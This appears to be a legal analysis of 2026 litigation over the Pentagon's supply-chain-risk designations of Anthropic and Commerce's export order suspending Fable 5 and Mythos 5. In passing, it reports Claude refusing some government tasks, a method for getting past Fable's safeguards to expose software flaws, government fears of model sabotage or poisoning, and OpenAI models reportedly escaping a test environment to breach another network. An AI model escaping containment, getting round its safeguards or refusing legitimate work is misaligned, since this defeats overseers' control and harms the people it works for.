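According to Lawfare, Congress enacted § 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified Pentagon networks. § 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws have much in common. Under either, the Secretary must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ in ways that proved decisive:

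| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons | A wider range of information technology |
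| Notice | The Secretary must notify committees of Congress | The supplier must also get notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Congress sent all challenges under § 4713 to the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin therefore could not review the § 4713 designation, and Anthropic needed two lawsuits.

Section 3252 has its own restriction on lawsuits, which applies when the government limits disclosure of its decision. Lawfare argued that this restriction might protect only the choice to withhold information, leaving the designation open to challenge. In any case, the Pentagon filed its entire administrative record on the public docket.

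### Judge Lin's case for pretext

In a four-page memo giving the reasons for the § 3252 designation, Michael argued that Anthropic was a supply chain risk because it was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on its limits. Judge Lin disagreed because she read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, rather than open demands for contract terms.

That left the Pentagon's lawyers with a harder argument, that Anthropic's hostile public statements and its questions about how the military used Claude showed it might secretly sabotage its own model if it did not get its way. The judge found nothing to support inferring a risk of sabotage from stubborn negotiating.

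She then turned to the order of events. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, but Michael's memo is dated the following Monday, 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The only earlier document offered in support was a contractor's background report from 26 February, two days after the ultimatum, and it contained no evidence of the risks Michael described. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was in charge of research and engineering, wrote it while still negotiating with Anthropic.

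The government relied on *Biden v. Texas* to defend Hegseth's early preference for the result. Judge Lin answered that the agency in that case had spent weeks reconsidering a question it had already examined.

Judge Lin found no trace of Michael's concern in the emails or files from the three months he had been dealing with Anthropic. He could honestly have written down in a day what he had learned in that time, but those records should then show some sign of his concern. Before 2 March the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic, even though its own security agency had vetted the company.

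The Pentagon's explanation also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. But Anthropic has no access to installed models, which do not change on their own. It can only offer a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. Michael's next declaration, on 24 March, dropped the shut-off claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were calling the threat "model poisoning", and they wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

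The government deserves credit for dropping a claim it could not support. But Michael's memo had described a mid-operation shutdown as the main danger, so the correction removed the main reason Hegseth had been given when he signed.

Judge Lin also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the product he then called a risk. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here". The email was outside the administrative record, and Lin said her finding of pretext did not depend on it. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The government gave no evidence to explain why it would do this with a company it considered an intolerable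 risk.

Finally, nothing in the record showed that the Pentagon had weighed milder options. It could have removed Claude from its systems through ordinary purchasing rules, with Anthropic's help. Hegseth had to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered and why they would not work. The six identical letters he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any alternatives.

### The retaliation claim

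The same-decision test comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about an Ohio teacher. A school board declined to renew his contract, citing both his call to a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress and his obscene gestures at pupils. Only the call was protected speech. The Court did not want the teacher to lose his job for speaking, or to keep a job he would have lost anyway just because he had spoken. It therefore let the board win if the board could prove that it would have made the same decision without the call.

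Judge Lin cited *Hartman v. Moore* (2006) for the same test. In that case, a businessman said postal inspectors had him prosecuted for lobbying against the Postal Service. *Hartman* also added a requirement that plaintiffs alleging retaliatory prosecution show there was no probable cause. That requirement does not apply to a company that has lost government business.

Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial motivating factor. Judge Lin relied on the posts and on Michael's memo, which described four steps by which the risk had grown:

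- Anthropic insisted on terms that limited the Pentagon more than the law did.
- It asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions.
- It used the talks for its own publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- It questioned the use of its technology during active military operations.

Michael wrote his complaint about the press into the document that justified the designation. That makes it direct evidence of a forbidden motive, and much stronger evidence than an insult on television.

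The government then had to prove that the remaining factors would have led to the same decision. Its lawyers said that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause privately. Judge Lin rejected this for several reasons. The limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and granted Anthropic high-level clearances. The "approval role" was Michael's description of Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called. Anthropic's questioning of an operation involved one remark by an executive to a military software supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to that use.

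She also relied on a brief in which the government said that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of the contract. She took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have prevented the designation. This was one of her weaker points, because a lawyer's description of a continuing risk does not show what Hegseth would have done in February. He had told Anthropic on 24 February that it could avoid the designation by accepting the clause.

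The scope of the ban was better evidence. Trump's order covered agencies with no role in national security. Hegseth told contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military, and the government conceded that no statute allowed this. Measures so much wider than the danger suggest punishment. But Hegseth had threatened most of these measures on 24 February, before Amodei's statement, if Anthropic refused the clause.

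The government argued that hostile language proves little. A 2026 Ninth Circuit decision about federal employees' unions gave that argument some support, because the court had discounted hostile remarks in talking points issued alongside a presidential order. Judge Lin distinguished that case because Trump and Hegseth had put the hostile language in the orders themselves.

The government also has more freedom to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Judge Lin held that it had gone beyond the role of customer by telling private companies whom they could deal with, and that it would have lost even under the more lenient test for customers. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.

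She also found that Anthropic should have had notice before the designation. Michael had misunderstood how Claude worked, and Anthropic could easily have corrected him. As in *Hesai*, a general appeal to national security did not excuse the lack of notice.

### The D.C. Circuit's view of the risk

All three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel had declined in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered it. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict.

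Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in military systems was a risk covered by § 4713.

Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform as needed, even if there was no backdoor or plot. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which the company calls a constitution, and to refuse certain tasks. Katsas quoted Anthropic's own executives on this training, including Amodei, who had described it as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Katsas added that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. A dispute then arose over whether Anthropic's terms permitted the use of Claude in a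 current overseas operation.

This is the government's best argument in either case. If software refuses an order in the middle of an operation, the commander faces the same problem whether the maker meant harm or acted on principle. Tests may not reveal the problem in advance. At a hearing in the California case, Justice Department lawyers said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware (Huamani, 2026).

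Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Judge Lin on similar grounds. He thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

The evidence in the California case makes the risk look smaller. Judge Lin described a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version Anthropic builds for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new model on the kinds of tasks it plans to use the model for. This evidence does not rule out a refusal in a wartime situation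 the testers did not foresee.

Katsas read § 4713 to cover this kind of risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that he took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. In his words, the statute concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". He also held that courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" on assessments of national security.

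Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had argued that the Pentagon could stop buying a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would address the Pentagon's own purchases, but it would not by itself keep Claude out of products that other contractors build for the Pentagon. The majority was also concerned about those products.

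Katsas held that the Pentagon gave Anthropic prompt notice of the exclusion and its reasons, and then a fair chance to respond. Section 4713 lets an agency act first and give notice later in urgent cases. Judge Lin had no such provision to apply, and she found no emergency. It is hard to see one in the facts, since Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to consider the clause and planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

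### How the majority answered the charge of pretext

Anthropic's petition called the designation pretextual retaliation. Katsas treated that charge as a question of causation under the First Amendment. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but he could "discern no causal connection between the two". In his view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

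He relied on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract in 2025. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January 2026, and acted only when the talks failed.

Katsas gave Hegseth's post little weight because such rhetoric, he wrote, "seldom provides a sound basis for judging the lawfulness" of executive action. He also read the post as supporting the government, because Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "veto power" over military decisions and called its conduct a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the Pentagon.

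Katsas's finding was about the evidence in one case. He did not rule that officials may retaliate if they also have a security reason, or that courts cannot examine motive when the Pentagon cites national security. A lab with clearer proof could still win a retaliation claim in the D.C. Circuit.

Katsas's reading of § 4713 had already made pretext much harder to show. The Pentagon had complained all along that Anthropic would not drop its limits. Judge Lin read § 3252 as not allowing a designation on that ground, so the government had to defend a fear of sabotage instead, and its evidence was so poor that the reason looked invented. Katsas read § 4713 as allowing a designation because of the limits themselves, so officials had no need to invent another reason.

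Some of Judge Lin's best evidence is therefore much weaker under § 4713. The threat to use the Defense Production Act and the "very close" email are hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic was a saboteur, but easy to explain if the Pentagon wanted Claude and objected only to the conditions. When a statute allows more kinds of reasons, officials will less often have to hide their real one, and courts will less often find a mismatch.

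### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, thought § 4713 did not authorise the designation. She had called it "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

Henderson argued in her dissent that Congress wrote the statute to deal with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. In this statute, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests that it also refers to hostile acts. Henderson also relied on the law's legislative history. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority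 for preferring a dictionary to Congress's account of the threats it had in mind.

She also warned that, on the majority's reading, a supplier that is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon thinks unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product. Software companies routinely limit how customers may use their products. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, fears that the Pentagon could now use § 4713 to pressure suppliers over ordinary contract terms.

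The majority's reading has some support in the text. Congress had the wording of § 3252 when it wrote § 4713, and it replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". The Secretary must still find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. That should protect a company whose limits have no bearing on security, but how much it does depends on how willing the court is to check the finding. Henderson's reading seems better to me on the statute as a whole, since a law about sabotage and stolen data is an odd way to settle disputes over licence terms.

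Henderson did not rule on the retaliation claim because her reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. She took no position on Katsas's view of why the Pentagon acted.

### Law or facts?

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | § 3252, which requires a risk of hostile or covert acts | § 4713, which requires no bad motive |
| Actions under review | The § 3252 designation, Hegseth's post and agencies' compliance with Trump's order | The § 4713 designation |
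| Record | The administrative record, declarations and the 4 March email | A four-volume appendix, including Anthropic's account of how it trains Claude |
| Main risk considered | Secret sabotage by Anthropic | Claude refusing a task because of its training or Anthropic's terms |
| Inference about motive | Officials wanted to make an example of a critic | Officials objected to a contract term |
| Deference | Owed on security, but the Pentagon had no articulable basis for its fear | "More deference" on security assessments |

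The courts disagreed about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk mostly because they applied different statutes. If § 3252 meant what Katsas took § 4713 to mean, Anthropic's limits might have made the company a supply chain risk, though Judge Lin could still have faulted the Pentagon for ignoring milder options. If Katsas had agreed with Henderson that § 4713 requires hostile intent, he would have had to decide whether the fear of sabotage had any basis.

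The law explains much less of the disagreement over retaliation. Both courts required Anthropic to show that its speech had caused the government's action. Judge Lin found that it had, so the government had to meet the same-decision test, which it never reached before Judge Katsas because he found no link. The courts were also reviewing different actions. The measures Judge Lin struck down included the order to every contractor to cut ties, which was some of the best evidence of punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

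Mostly, though, the courts read the same events differently. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic's speech could not be the cause of the ban, because the company had spoken out for years without being punished. Judge Lin ruled out Anthropic's limits on similar grounds, since it had kept them for two years without being punished. Neither inference is strong, because timing cannot separate the two explanations. In early 2026 the Pentagon was demanding a new clause while Anthropic resisted it in public, and Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a contract refusal and a public criticism.

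The other evidence suggests that the motives were mixed. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown, so it is hard to accept that the company's speech played no part. Judge Lin was more convincing on this point than Katsas. But she gave too little weight to the ultimatum of 24 February, which is good evidence that Hegseth would have designated Anthropic even if it had refused quietly. A quiet refusal by another lab would have been a useful test, but Hegseth said that no other supplier had raised these concerns.

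Judge Lin also decided the case without a trial, which she could do only if no reasonable factfinder could have sided with the government on the evidence. The government can point out that two appeals court judges looked at much the same events and sided with it. Anthropic's best reply is that the D.C. Circuit reviewed a different designation under a different statute, and that the government bore the burden of proof on the same-decision test and offered little evidence.

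### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive.

If the full court adopts Henderson's reading of § 4713, the designation fails regardless of why Hegseth acted. If it keeps the majority's reading, the retaliation claim matters much more, and the judges would have to decide whether Michael's complaints about the press show a causal link.

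In California, the government appealed Judge Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Judge Lin's August decision resolved the claims themselves, and a final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not bind the Ninth Circuit, which could agree with it on motive and still hold that § 3252 requires an adversary.

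## Could a court review the order that took two models offline, or informal limits on release?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline under an export-control law that Congress exempted from the APA. A court therefore could not have reviewed the order for poor reasoning, or for pretext as the Supreme Court did in the census case. It could still have heard constitutional claims and a very narrow claim that the department had exceeded its powers. No court ruled on these questions, because the department withdrew the order after 18 days and a customer that had sued dropped its case.

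### From launch to withdrawal

In April, Anthropic gave a few dozen companies and agencies access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so they could repair their own systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it is essentially Mythos with safeguards added for public use.

Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Such a letter immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department fairly regularly uses them to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter instead covered everyone in the world who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, including Anthropic's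 own staff. He threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody that night.

On 26 June, Lutnick let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Steptoe reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. Commerce's AI testers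 had also checked a new safety filter.

### Conflicting accounts of the reason

In the letter of 12 June, Lutnick cited legal powers but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

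Other explanations followed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes those given by Anthropic, Hegseth and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. S&P Global (2026) reports what Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July.

| Who | Account of the order |
|---|---|
| Lutnick, letter of 12 June | Cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, without any facts |
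| Sacks | A partner trusted by both sides had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. |
| Anthropic | The method was narrow. It exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. |
| Hegseth, social media post | "Every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out |
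| Kessler, July testimony | The order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call |

Sacks and Anthropic agree that somebody had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic later attributed the discovery to Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Steptoe, whose description falls between the two accounts, says the method got the model to point out flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit one.

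Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused a request matters just as much, because if officials gave the company a clear choice and it said no, the order looks like a last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request. It says the government had offered only verbal evidence, and it calls the order a misunderstanding. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

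The legal grounds in the letter fit Sacks's account reasonably well, since a hostile intelligence service could use the same method. Officials also had a good reason not to publish details that would help attackers. But the letter was private, so Lutnick could have given Anthropic the facts without publishing them.

The breadth of the order is harder to explain. A weakness in Fable's safeguards does not by itself justify restricting Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government could answer that it had to stop all foreign access until it knew who was using the models, and that it restored Mythos first because it could vet the users. That sequence is consistent with a real fear of misuse.

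Critics also objected that the government had singled out one lab. Frazier, in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026), argued that if the danger justified the order, officials should have been sending letters to other labs too. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models, which suggests that their concern went beyond Anthropic. But that was a request made before launch, while Anthropic received an order after its models were already out. The government also left OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 alone, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws.

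When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department, but did not say when it did its work. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Such contact could have prompted a proper evaluation. Kessler's account is strong if the Center finished testing before 12 June. If it started afterwards, the government would have much the same problem as the Pentagon, which wrote its memo after Hegseth had announced the ban.

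Lutnick's explanation for lifting the order raises further doubt about its security rationale. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). A new filter would address a security flaw, but a promise to coordinate future launches looks more like something officials wanted anyway. Officials could reply that the promise would stop the same problem from recurring.

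The public evidence does not show which account is right. Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Such models do pose a real danger. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Sen. Schiff's office, says that in July OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another organisation's network. This makes the government's fear more credible, but it cannot show what Lutnick was thinking a month earlier.

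### The exemption from the APA

A court would normally settle such a dispute by asking for the administrative record, but Congress prevented this for export controls. Under *50 U.S.C. § 4821* (Justia, 2024), with two exceptions, "the functions exercised under this subchapter shall not be subject to" a list of APA sections, including those on public rulemaking, agency hearings and judicial review. The exceptions concern penalties, so they would not have helped Anthropic unless the government had tried to fine it.

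The exemption removes most of the arguments a challenger would want to make. A judge cannot ask under the APA whether Lutnick considered a narrower restriction, explained a change of policy or gave a contrived reason. The government also has no APA record to file.

The government can defend this arrangement. If Commerce had to publish a proposal before it restricted a dangerous item, a seller could ship the item abroad while the department was reading comments. If a court paused a restriction by mistake, it could not get back an item exported during the pause.

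The D.C. Circuit has made it difficult to argue that the exemption covers only functions under the export law and that banning people from using a chatbot is not one of them. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the challengers also argued that Commerce had gone beyond the export law, but the court held that they could not use the APA.

But § 4821 is narrower than the Temporary Protected Status clause in *Mullin v. Doe*, which barred judicial review of "any determination". It rules out claims under the APA but not other kinds of lawsuit. Challengers must still choose defendants carefully, because one of the excluded APA sections contains the government's general consent to be sued. A suit to stop a named official from acting unconstitutionally or beyond their legal authority traditionally does not need that consent.

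### What an ultra vires claim would require

Changji operates a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the US government has found that China subjects Uyghurs to forced labour. In 2020, the Commerce Department added the company to a list of foreign parties that generally cannot receive US exports. Changji denied using forced labour and sued.

Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion against Anthropic in the Pentagon case, applied the usual strict test for ultra vires claims. Such a claim can succeed only if the agency plainly violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute and Congress has not expressly barred this kind of claim.

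Changji argued that the law allowed Commerce to list companies over matters such as weapons and terrorism, but not human rights. Katsas found nothing that prohibited listing a company over human rights. He relied on a clause that lets the Secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out the law, as long as nothing else prohibits it. Commerce could use the same clause to defend an AI restriction.

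Changji also said that Commerce had not given the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation required. Katsas replied that judges in these cases may not "flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation", since that would restore the review Congress had removed. A judge who cannot review whether an explanation is adequate is unlikely to examine whether it is a pretext.

The Supreme Court was equally strict in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The commission had licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas, and the state and a local business argued that it had no authority to do so. They had not been parties to the licensing, so they could not use the normal route to court and brought an ultra vires claim instead. The Court ruled against them 6–3, holding that they had presented an ordinary statutory dispute as an ultra vires claim, and that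 opponents of a licence already had an adequate way to get review. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called such claims "a Hail Mary pass", repeating a description from one of his earlier opinions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses*.

This test weakens even the most obvious objection to the June letter. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in certain countries, yet he restricted users in every country. Under the APA, a court might well have set the order aside because of that mismatch. But Katsas doubted that violating a regulation, rather than a statute, can support an ultra vires claim.

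A procedural argument has a better basis because it rests on the statute. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that they believed the law requires before the department controls an emerging technology. Kessler testified that the order had no interagency review and needed none. The government can add that the same section permits interim controls, which would be little use in an emergency if the department had to finish a public process first. The claim requires a plain violation, so a judge could reject it by finding that reply merely plausible.

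### Is remote use of a model an "export"?

A challenger's broadest argument is that Lutnick tried to control something that is not an export. When someone in Toronto uses Fable, the model runs on a server and sends back an answer. The user never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work.

Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so the government could probably stop some of Anthropic's foreign engineers from handling the weights. That would not affect ordinary customers.

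Commerce's past guidance supports the challengers. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on the department's website. They treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

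The government could answer that heavy users can copy much of a model's capabilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the US as a deemed export.

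The government has a better argument based on the models' answers. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model gives a foreign user the information needed for a cyberattack, that information does cross the border. Commerce could then say it had to block all foreign use because Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone make.

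The challengers have the better reading for ordinary uses, such as drafting a contract, but that may not be enough for an ultra vires claim. The *Harvard Law Review* essay and Mayer Brown rely mostly on regulations, past guidance and the unpassed bill, none of which is a clear statutory prohibition. In *Changji*, Katsas gave no weight to a similar bill and applied extra deference because the export law concerns national security. A challenger could attack that extra deference, since courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but would still have to show a plain violation.

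### Constitutional claims

Section 4821 does not bar constitutional claims. In the 1988 case about the Director of Central Intelligence's power to dismiss employees, the Supreme Court held that a dismissed employee could bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out, even though he could not challenge his dismissal under the APA.

Pretext would matter most in a **retaliation** claim. Anthropic had criticised the administration's policies and was suing the Pentagon, and the Constitution protects both. Hegseth's post suggests that at least one Cabinet member was pleased with the result. But Lutnick signed the order, and he has made no comparable statement. Commerce also lifted the order while Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon, which would be odd if the aim was to punish the company for suing.

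The government would also have a stronger argument under the same-decision test than it had in the Pentagon case, because it could point to a specific report from outside the government that reached officials shortly before they acted. Anthropic would have to show that officials treated similar reports about its rivals' models differently. A comparison between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 would not prove this if officials had received no such report about GPT-5.5.

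**Free speech** claims were used against export controls in the 1990s, when the digital rights group EFF fought controls on encryption software and helped establish that computer code can be protected speech. Fable's customers do not receive its code, so they would have to rely on their right to receive its answers. The government would cite *TikTok* and say that it was worried about what the answers could do, not about any opinion in them. But under the test in that case, a restriction must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A ban on every foreign user and every subject because of one method of finding software flaws is vulnerable, since the government would have to explain why it could not restrict cybersecurity answers alone.

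**Due process** claims depend on whether the government gave adequate notice. The *Ralls* and *Hesai* rulings required the government to show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo, and says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government could argue that this was an emergency, since the public was already using the model and somebody had found a way around its safeguards. It could also cite Sacks's account that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, which would mean the company already knew what the problem was. Anthropic would first have to show that it had lost a protected right. Courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade abroad, so its US contracts are a better basis for that claim.

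A customer's due process claim would be weaker. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's authority to receive certain public funds, because the action was against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. The government could argue that people who lost access to Fable were also harmed only indirectly.

### Legion's lawsuit

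One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued anyway. The San Jose company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. It filed the suit on 23 June in federal court in Washington, D.C., and named Lutnick among the defendants, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction.

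Legion alleged that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Section 4821 would have been an immediate obstacle to the APA claim. The emergency powers law protects trade in "informational materials", which Legion argued include Fable. The export law that Lutnick cited has no such protection, so Legion would first have had to show that the protection applied to his order.

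Legion was in a better position on standing. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had lost the tool at the centre of its development work. The government could have objected that Anthropic, not Lutnick, chose to cut off American users. But in the census case all nine justices accepted that states could sue over other people's predictable responses to a government decision. Anthropic's shutdown was at least as predictable, and the order covered Legion's Canadian developers directly. Anthropic was also trying to restore access, so a court order would probably have helped.

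Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The case therefore ended because Legion chose to drop it after the order was withdrawn, not because a court ruled it moot.

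Legion might have been able to continue its suit. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man keep suing over his placement on the No Fly List after the government had taken him off it, because officials had not shown that they would not put him back for the same reasons. Legion could have quoted Kessler, who told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The government would have answered that it had approved a new filter for Fable, and that any future order would concern another model and other facts. That answer is reasonable, but if courts accepted it, officials could restrict one model after another for a few weeks each and never face a judgment.

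Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may be faster than litigation, and Anthropic got its models back online in 18 days, while its lawsuits against the Pentagon have lasted months. In return, Anthropic promised to coordinate future launches, which gives the government some influence over later models without another written order.

### A voluntary process and a staged release

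On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a process in which labs may show the government a model for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the government had reportedly planned on 90 days before companies lobbied against it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that a classified threshold determines which models the process covers.

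OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of organisations instead of the general public. It said it did so at the government's request and called this a "short-term step" towards wider release. Accounts differ on who chose the group. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part, while Steptoe writes that the White House approved about 20 organisations and that the list is not public. The process worked much like a licence if officials could veto names, but OpenAI kept control of the release if it only told them who was taking part.

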